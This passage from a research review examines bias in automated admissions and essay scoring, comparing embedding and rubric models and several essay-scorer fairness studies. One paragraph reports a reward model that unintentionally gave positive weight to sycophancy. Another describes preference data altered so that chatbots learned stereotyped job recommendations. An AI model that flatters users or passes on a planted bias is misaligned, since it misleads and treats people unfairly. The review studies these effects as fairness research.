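| Unaltered embeddings, averaged over swapped copies | 0.996 | Zero by construction | Usually the best of the three methods that adjust embeddings, but substantially fewer women than with the rubric |
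| Rubric features | 0.617 | Near zero | Most balanced by gender, with the highest fair scores |

The rubric models were competitive but sometimes behind on the classes' previous grades and scores on the GRE, a standard admissions test. The main pattern held when the researchers replaced ridge regression with a lasso or random forests. It also held when they gave the advantage to white applicants instead of men, although that test covered only domestic applicants and had no audit.

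#### Why fewer features gave better predictions

More information usually improves a prediction, but it may not when the training labels are biased. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) considered a model that predicts the biased label from some basic features and one extra feature. They proved that if the model's predictions have no positive correlation with the true outcome among cases with the same basic features, then a model without the extra feature predicts the true outcome at least as well.

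Their example is a court that wants to predict crime but has data only on arrests. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model can therefore improve predictions of arrest while worsening predictions of crime.

In the admissions study, the officers based their scores almost entirely on information in the rubric. Among applicants with the same rubric features, the rest of the embedding contained little information about the fair score but a great deal about the injected bonus. A model using both the embedding and the rubric predicted the biased scores better than the rubric alone did, but predicted the fair scores worse.

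### What this implies for training on swapped copies

The researchers did not train a model on gender-swapped copies, but their results suggest what would happen. Suppose a man and a woman both deserve 12 points, but the biased training scores give the man 13 and the woman 11. The developer adds a female version of the man's application, still labelled 13, and a male version of the woman's, still labelled 11. Applications that read as a man's and those that read as a woman's now both average 12, so names and pronouns no longer predict the score.

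But the swaps leave the subtler cues in place, so a model that detects them can still learn the 2-point difference. Training on swapped copies should therefore have much the same effect as redaction, leaving little audit bias but a remaining gap between real men and women. Tokpo and colleagues found this pattern with biographies.

Swapped copies would also remove the baseline difference, as averaging did, and so could penalise women for qualifications that the embedding misses. If the encoder is frozen, they would not lower the probe's AUC of 0.996.

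Adding fairly scored applications would instead reduce the bias in the labels. If half of the training scores were fair and the other half had an advantage of 1 point each way, the average advantage would be half a point. For a linear model, the formula gives an audit bias of about −0.64 + 0.91 = 0.27, compared with 1.18. This approach requires raters who are known to judge fairly, whereas a program can easily make swapped copies.

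### What a readable model can reveal

Each rubric feature has a name, so a person can ask why it raises a model's prediction. The 40 embedding coordinates in the lasso that Borchers and colleagues fitted to pupils' answers have no such names. But a model with readable features can still be complicated. With structured data and indicators for missing information, the rubric models had 811 inputs, many of them overlapping, and a linear model can divide weight among overlapping features arbitrarily.

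A readable model can also learn a bias. In another test, the researchers gave the advantage to applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric models still had almost no audit bias and admitted more women than the embedding models did. But as the advantage grew, the fair scores of the applicants they admitted fell, eventually below those of the applicants admitted by the embedding models. The rubric lists the applicant's subject, so the rubric models could reward it directly.

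The benefit is that someone can notice such a weight and change it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did this with a model that rates a chatbot's answers during training. They scored answers on 89 named behaviours and fitted weights on those behaviours to match a language model's preferences. With one of the three language models they tested, the weight on sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) was positive, which nobody had intended. When they trained the chatbot with a penalty instead, its ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The admissions study did not test whether officers could spot a biased weight among hundreds.

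### How far the results reach

The study's standard of fairness favours the rubric because the researchers built the rubric from the officers' scoring guide and treated the officers' scores as the truth. The rubric was therefore bound to contain most of what determines a fair score. The researchers checked this with another outcome, the first-year grades in core quantitative courses of students who enrolled in 2024. Compared with embedding models, rubric models again chose students with higher grades, and the gender mix of their choices changed less as the researchers biased the training grades. But this check covers only applicants who were admitted and enrolled, because the others have no grades.

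The officers' scores may also be biased. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, the same three researchers (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American public policy master's programme, probably the same one. Officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for measured quality and for whether detection software classified the essay as AI-written. In 2025, 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones submitted at least one essay that the software classified as AI-written. The penalty could therefore lower international applicants' scores as a group, and a model trained on those scores could learn to score them lower too.

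All the main results come from one programme, with a bias the researchers designed. Gaebler and colleagues provide a second test in a different setting, although the team includes the same three researchers. They altered preference data so that chatbots learned to recommend jobs that match gender stereotypes. Ordinary neural networks trained on those preferences passed the bias on to the chatbot, and it spread to film recommendations. Models based on named behaviours passed on little of it. These models' rubric could record that a chatbot treated men and women differently but not which of them benefited, so it could not directly represent a preference for stereotypes.

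Writing a rubric also takes a lot of work. The researchers reviewed the officers' guidelines, watched them evaluate applications, joined committee discussions and checked disagreements by hand. A shorter list of features may be enough to prevent audit bias, which stayed near zero when the researchers used a random tenth of the 811 inputs. But the admitted class improved each time the number of features increased, so a school with a shorter rubric would probably admit weaker students.

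## Studies of automated scoring on real student work

Isley and colleagues could measure bias directly because they had added it themselves. Researchers who study real student writing can check whether a scoring model's errors differ between groups, and whether a probe can predict a student's group from the model's embeddings, but they have to infer the causes.

### American pupils' persuasive essays

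Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, used the full PERSUADE collection of 25,488 argumentative essays on 15 questions. They fine-tuned XLNet, a 2019 encoder that can read long texts, to predict the human score. On 10,356 test essays, the model's scores agreed with the human scores with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.864.

They compared groups by matching pupils on human score. For example, they compared girls who had scored 3 with boys who had scored 3, did the same for every other score and combined the results. The table gives the remaining gap in machine scores. A positive number means the first group received higher machine scores.

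| Groups compared | Gap in average human score (points) | Machine gap at equal human scores (standard deviations) | Gap expected from noise in the human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Black and White pupils | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Hispanic and White pupils | −0.34 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Asian and White pupils | −0.05 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Economically disadvantaged and other pupils | −0.67 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
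| English learners and other pupils | −0.66 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Pupils with and without a disability | −0.61 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

Only the first two machine gaps were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Kwako and Ormerod conclude that XLNet slightly magnified differences already present in the human scores.

Noise in the human scores could produce much of this pattern without any bias in the model. An essay with a score of 4 from a group that averages 3 is more likely to have been lucky than one from a group that averages 4. Let $r$ be the reliability of the human scores, which is the share of their variation that reflects real quality. The best estimate of an essay's quality, given its score $h$ and its group's average $\mu_g$, is $\mu_g + r(h-\mu_g)$. Two essays with the same score from different groups therefore differ in expected quality by

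$$(1-r)(\mu_1-\mu_2).$$

Two raters of these essays agreed with a kappa of 0.745. Treating that kappa as the reliability of a single rating gives a reliability of about 0.85 for a score that combines both, so about 15% of the difference between the group averages remains after matching essays on that score. The last column of the table shows the gaps this would produce, assuming that a standard deviation is about one point. A scorer that judged every essay perfectly would still seem to mark English learners down by about 0.1. Noise in the human ratings accounts for only about half of the gaps by gender and between Black and White pupils, and it predicts a gap in the wrong direction for Asian pupils.

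The gaps for English learners were also larger on individual questions than overall. On nine of the 11 questions with complete results, English learners' machine scores were more than 0.10 below those of other pupils with the same human score, and on one the gap was 0.37. These estimates are rough, and none was statistically significant on its own. The overall gap may be smaller because English learners were unevenly spread across questions and the model's scores were further from the human scores on some questions than on others.

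#### What the scorer's embeddings revealed

Kwako and Ormerod then froze the scorer and trained linear probes on the vector from which it calculates its score. The probes could identify gender, race, disability, poverty and English-learner status only weakly, with a kappa below 0.4 in almost every case. The exception was English-learner status on a question about distance learning, where kappa reached 0.75. An XLNet trained only to recognise English learners from the same essays reached a kappa of 0.77, so training the scorer to predict scores had removed little of that signal.

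They treat the separate model's result as an upper bound, but the probe sometimes did better. On a question about exploring Venus, the probe's kappa was 0.33 for English learners and 0.28 for disability, compared with 0.16 and 0.13 for the separate model. As in Song and Raghunathan's authorship tests, a large network trained on few examples can miss information in the text.

The amount of leakage did not correspond to the size of the gaps. On the questions about driverless cars and a supposed face on Mars, the probe's kappa for learners was 0.00, but the machine gaps were 0.37 and 0.33, wider than the 0.28 on distance learning. The probes also did not measure conditional leakage. Learners averaged 2.69 and other pupils 3.35, so the probe may have relied partly on essay quality. Kwako and Ormerod say they cannot tell whether the scorer used the leaked information.

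### When GPT-4o recognises the writer

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had GPT-4o score 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six questions. They gave it instructions and three scored examples instead of training it, and did not examine its embeddings. In separate sessions, they asked it to guess each writer's gender and whether the writer was a native English speaker, and allowed it to answer "uncertain".

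GPT-4o guessed gender for only about 8% of the essays, but 92% of those guesses were right. It guessed language background for nearly all of them and was right 82% of the time. But most of the writers were native speakers, and on five of the six questions, always answering "native" would have been right more often. The exception was the distance-learning question, where GPT-4o was right 86% of the time and always answering "native" would have been right 75% of the time. Non-native speakers wrote 374 of the 1,498 essays on that question, but only 26 to 60 on each of the others. The small numbers on the other questions may also explain why Kwako and Ormerod's probe recognised learners so much better on the distance-learning question.

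Yang and colleagues then fitted a regression to GPT-4o's scoring errors, giving extra weight to the smaller group. The coefficients imply these average errors, in points on a 1-to-6 scale.

| Writer | GPT-4o guessed the language background correctly | Wrong guess or "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Non-native speaker | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The error for non-native speakers was about twice as large when GPT-4o recognised them as non-native. This extra error (the interaction term, 0.502) was statistically significant overall, but by question it was significantly positive on three, significantly negative on one and not significantly different from zero on two. There was no consistent pattern for gender.

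These results do not show that GPT-4o scored writers differently because it identified them as non-native. It probably identifies non-native writers by their mistakes in English, so the correctly identified group contains the essays with the most conspicuous mistakes. The scores may differ because GPT-4o weighs such mistakes differently from the human raters. To test this, researchers could correct the mistakes in each essay and score it again, or give GPT-4o the same essay with different statements about the writer.

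The native-speaker label is also a problem. Yang and colleagues appear to have based it on the collection's record of which pupils schools had identified as English learners, so a fluent bilingual pupil would count as a native speaker. Schools also identify learners partly by how well they write English, so the two groups differ by definition in a skill the essay is meant to show.

### Short answers, French exams and a smaller encoder

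Andersen and colleagues (2025) used RoBERTa embeddings to score 38,722 German answers from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Their methods are the closest match to those in earlier sections. They found no discernible difference by gender and a small bias by language.

In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) trained eight types of model, all based on a French encoder, on 27,683 essays from a French certification exam. Their human scores were better than those in most studies, because two raters, and sometimes a third, had marked each essay. They found no bias by gender or by the language candidates used most in daily life, except among 791 essays on which the two raters had disagreed by two of the exam's six levels. Among those essays, language explained up to 20% of the variation in one measure of error. Each model was tested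 on only about a tenth of the essays, so chance may account for part of this effect.

They also tested the models on 961 essays, each rated by 9 to 55 people, and found no bias. The apparent language bias may therefore have come partly from unreliable human scores. But the sample included few writers from most language groups, so the test could easily have missed a bias against a small group.

Ch'ng and Chua (2026), in *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on ASAP 2.0, a collection of about 24,000 American pupils' essays. They compared the model's errors between groups without matching pupils by score, and 15 of 19 comparisons showed no significant difference. Disability was one of the exceptions, and the difference was in favour of pupils with disabilities. Human raters gave them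 2.36 on average and the model gave them 2.56, while other pupils' average rose only from 3.03 to 3.13.

Kwako and Ormerod found the opposite for pupils with disabilities, who received slightly lower machine scores than other pupils with the same human scores. A fair but imperfect scorer could produce both results. When pupils are not matched on human scores, noisy predictions raise a low-scoring group's average machine score, as in Loukina and colleagues' simulation. Matching on noisy human scores makes the group's machine scores look low instead, because its matched essays tend to be slightly weaker than those of other pupils.

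When Ch'ng and Chua added each pupil's demographic details to the text, the model's kappa fell from 0.727 to 0.656, and only 12 comparisons showed no significant difference. By contrast, Shen and colleagues' small networks became fairer when the demographic group was an input.

### What human scores cannot settle

Suppose raters and a model each make some average error for each group. When researchers subtract the human gap from the machine gap, the groups' real difference in quality cancels out, which leaves

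$$(e^{\text{machine}}_1-e^{\text{machine}}_2)-(e^{\text{human}}_1-e^{\text{human}}_2),$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the average errors for the two groups. The result is 0 if the raters and the model share the same bias, as in the two-number example. If only the raters favour the first group, by 0.2 points, the result is −0.2, and a fair model looks biased against that group. Kwako and Ormerod accept that XLNet may be fairer than the raters even though it widened some gaps. The same limit applies to the studies that added synthetic answers for English learners, because they too measured bias against human scores.

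Gayed's TOEFL results show how hard it is to tell bias from real differences. Gayed compared the model's scores for each first language with the average in the same score band. Averaged over the bands, German speakers were 0.55 standard deviations above the band average, and Japanese and Korean speakers were 0.34 below it. The order of the languages was nearly the same in all three bands. The number of training essays per language did not explain the differences, because Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost equal numbers (56 and 52), but Spanish speakers were 0.11 above the average.

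However, the languages fall in almost the same order when ranked by the share of essays that human raters put in the top band (rank correlation 0.96, calculated from Gayed's counts). Hindi speakers, second by human scores, were also well above the model's average, so the pattern is not simply a split between European and East Asian languages. These results favour the explanation that the stronger groups also wrote better essays within each band, but they do not rule out bias.

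High agreement with human raters does not show that a model's scores are unbiased. In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026), which covers exams that pupils in England usually take at 16, language models agreed with an examiner on English essays more closely than two examiners agreed with each other, though the test had only eight English questions. A model can do this without being better than an examiner at every judgment. If examiners make independent errors and their scores correlate at $r$, a perfect judge's scores would correlate at $\sqrt{r}$ with each examiner's. With $r = 0.64$, that is 0.8, so a model that reached 0.7 would exceed the examiners' agreement with each other but still fall well short of a perfect judge. Errors that examiners share raise their agreement, so a bias common to all of them makes their scores look more reliable.

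Models with similar spreads of error also differed in how harshly they marked. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were close to neutral, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open model Gemma 4 26B were the harshest.

How researchers construct the human score can also change the comparison. On Wilkens and colleagues' main set, individual raters matched the final level for 75% of essays and the best model matched it for 60%, but the raters' own marks had helped to set that level. On the essays with many raters, two randomly chosen raters matched the final level for 59% and 65% of essays, and the same model matched it for 67%. Grades given by one person, such as the teachers' mathematics grades that Borchers and colleagues studied, are an even weaker standard.

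### Matched samples and anchor questions

Matching pupils by human score removes the most obvious difference between groups, that some have more high-scoring essays. Researchers should also match within each question, since the questions differ in difficulty and in who answered them. Finer scores would help too, and Gayed suggests using the raters' original half-point scores or having another rater mark a sample of the essays. If German speakers' essays also scored higher on those measures than other essays in the same band, the model's higher scores for them would be at least partly justified.

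But matching cannot reveal a bias in the human scores, because it treats pupils with the same human score as equally good writers. Testing specialists address this with differential item functioning, which compares how pupils from different groups do on one question when their results on other questions show the same ability. These other questions, called anchors, must be unbiased.

Suppose the same test includes an essay and a set of anchor questions about writing. Among pupils with equal anchor results, raters score English learners' essays 0.3 points lower than other pupils' essays, and the model scores them 0.4 points lower. The model has added 0.1 to a gap that the raters may have created. Matching pupils on the anchors makes the raters' 0.3-point gap visible, so it can be investigated, while matching on the human essay score would have hidden it. If the human scores had shown no gap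 between pupils with equal anchor results, that would suggest the whole difference came from the model.

Anchor questions have limits. A small set of them measures ability imprecisely, which brings back the noise problem. If they are all biased in the same direction, they will not reveal the bias. An essay may also require skills that the anchors do not test, so a gap of 0.3 could still reflect a real difference. According to Kwako and Ormerod, PERSUADE has no anchor questions, and no public dataset allows this kind of analysis for essays. Kwako (2023), a dissertation on automated speaking tests, used the method and found that ways of removing bias are limited when the source of a group difference is unknown. For example, removing a difference in accent may make a speaking score fairer, but removing a difference in fluency may make it less accurate.

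Even a reliable measure of ability would not show that leakage causes a gap. Kwako and Ormerod propose reducing bias through a form of erasure, restricting the scorer to embedding directions that do not predict the pupil's group. Comparing scores before and after erasure would also show how much the scorer had relied on the removed directions.
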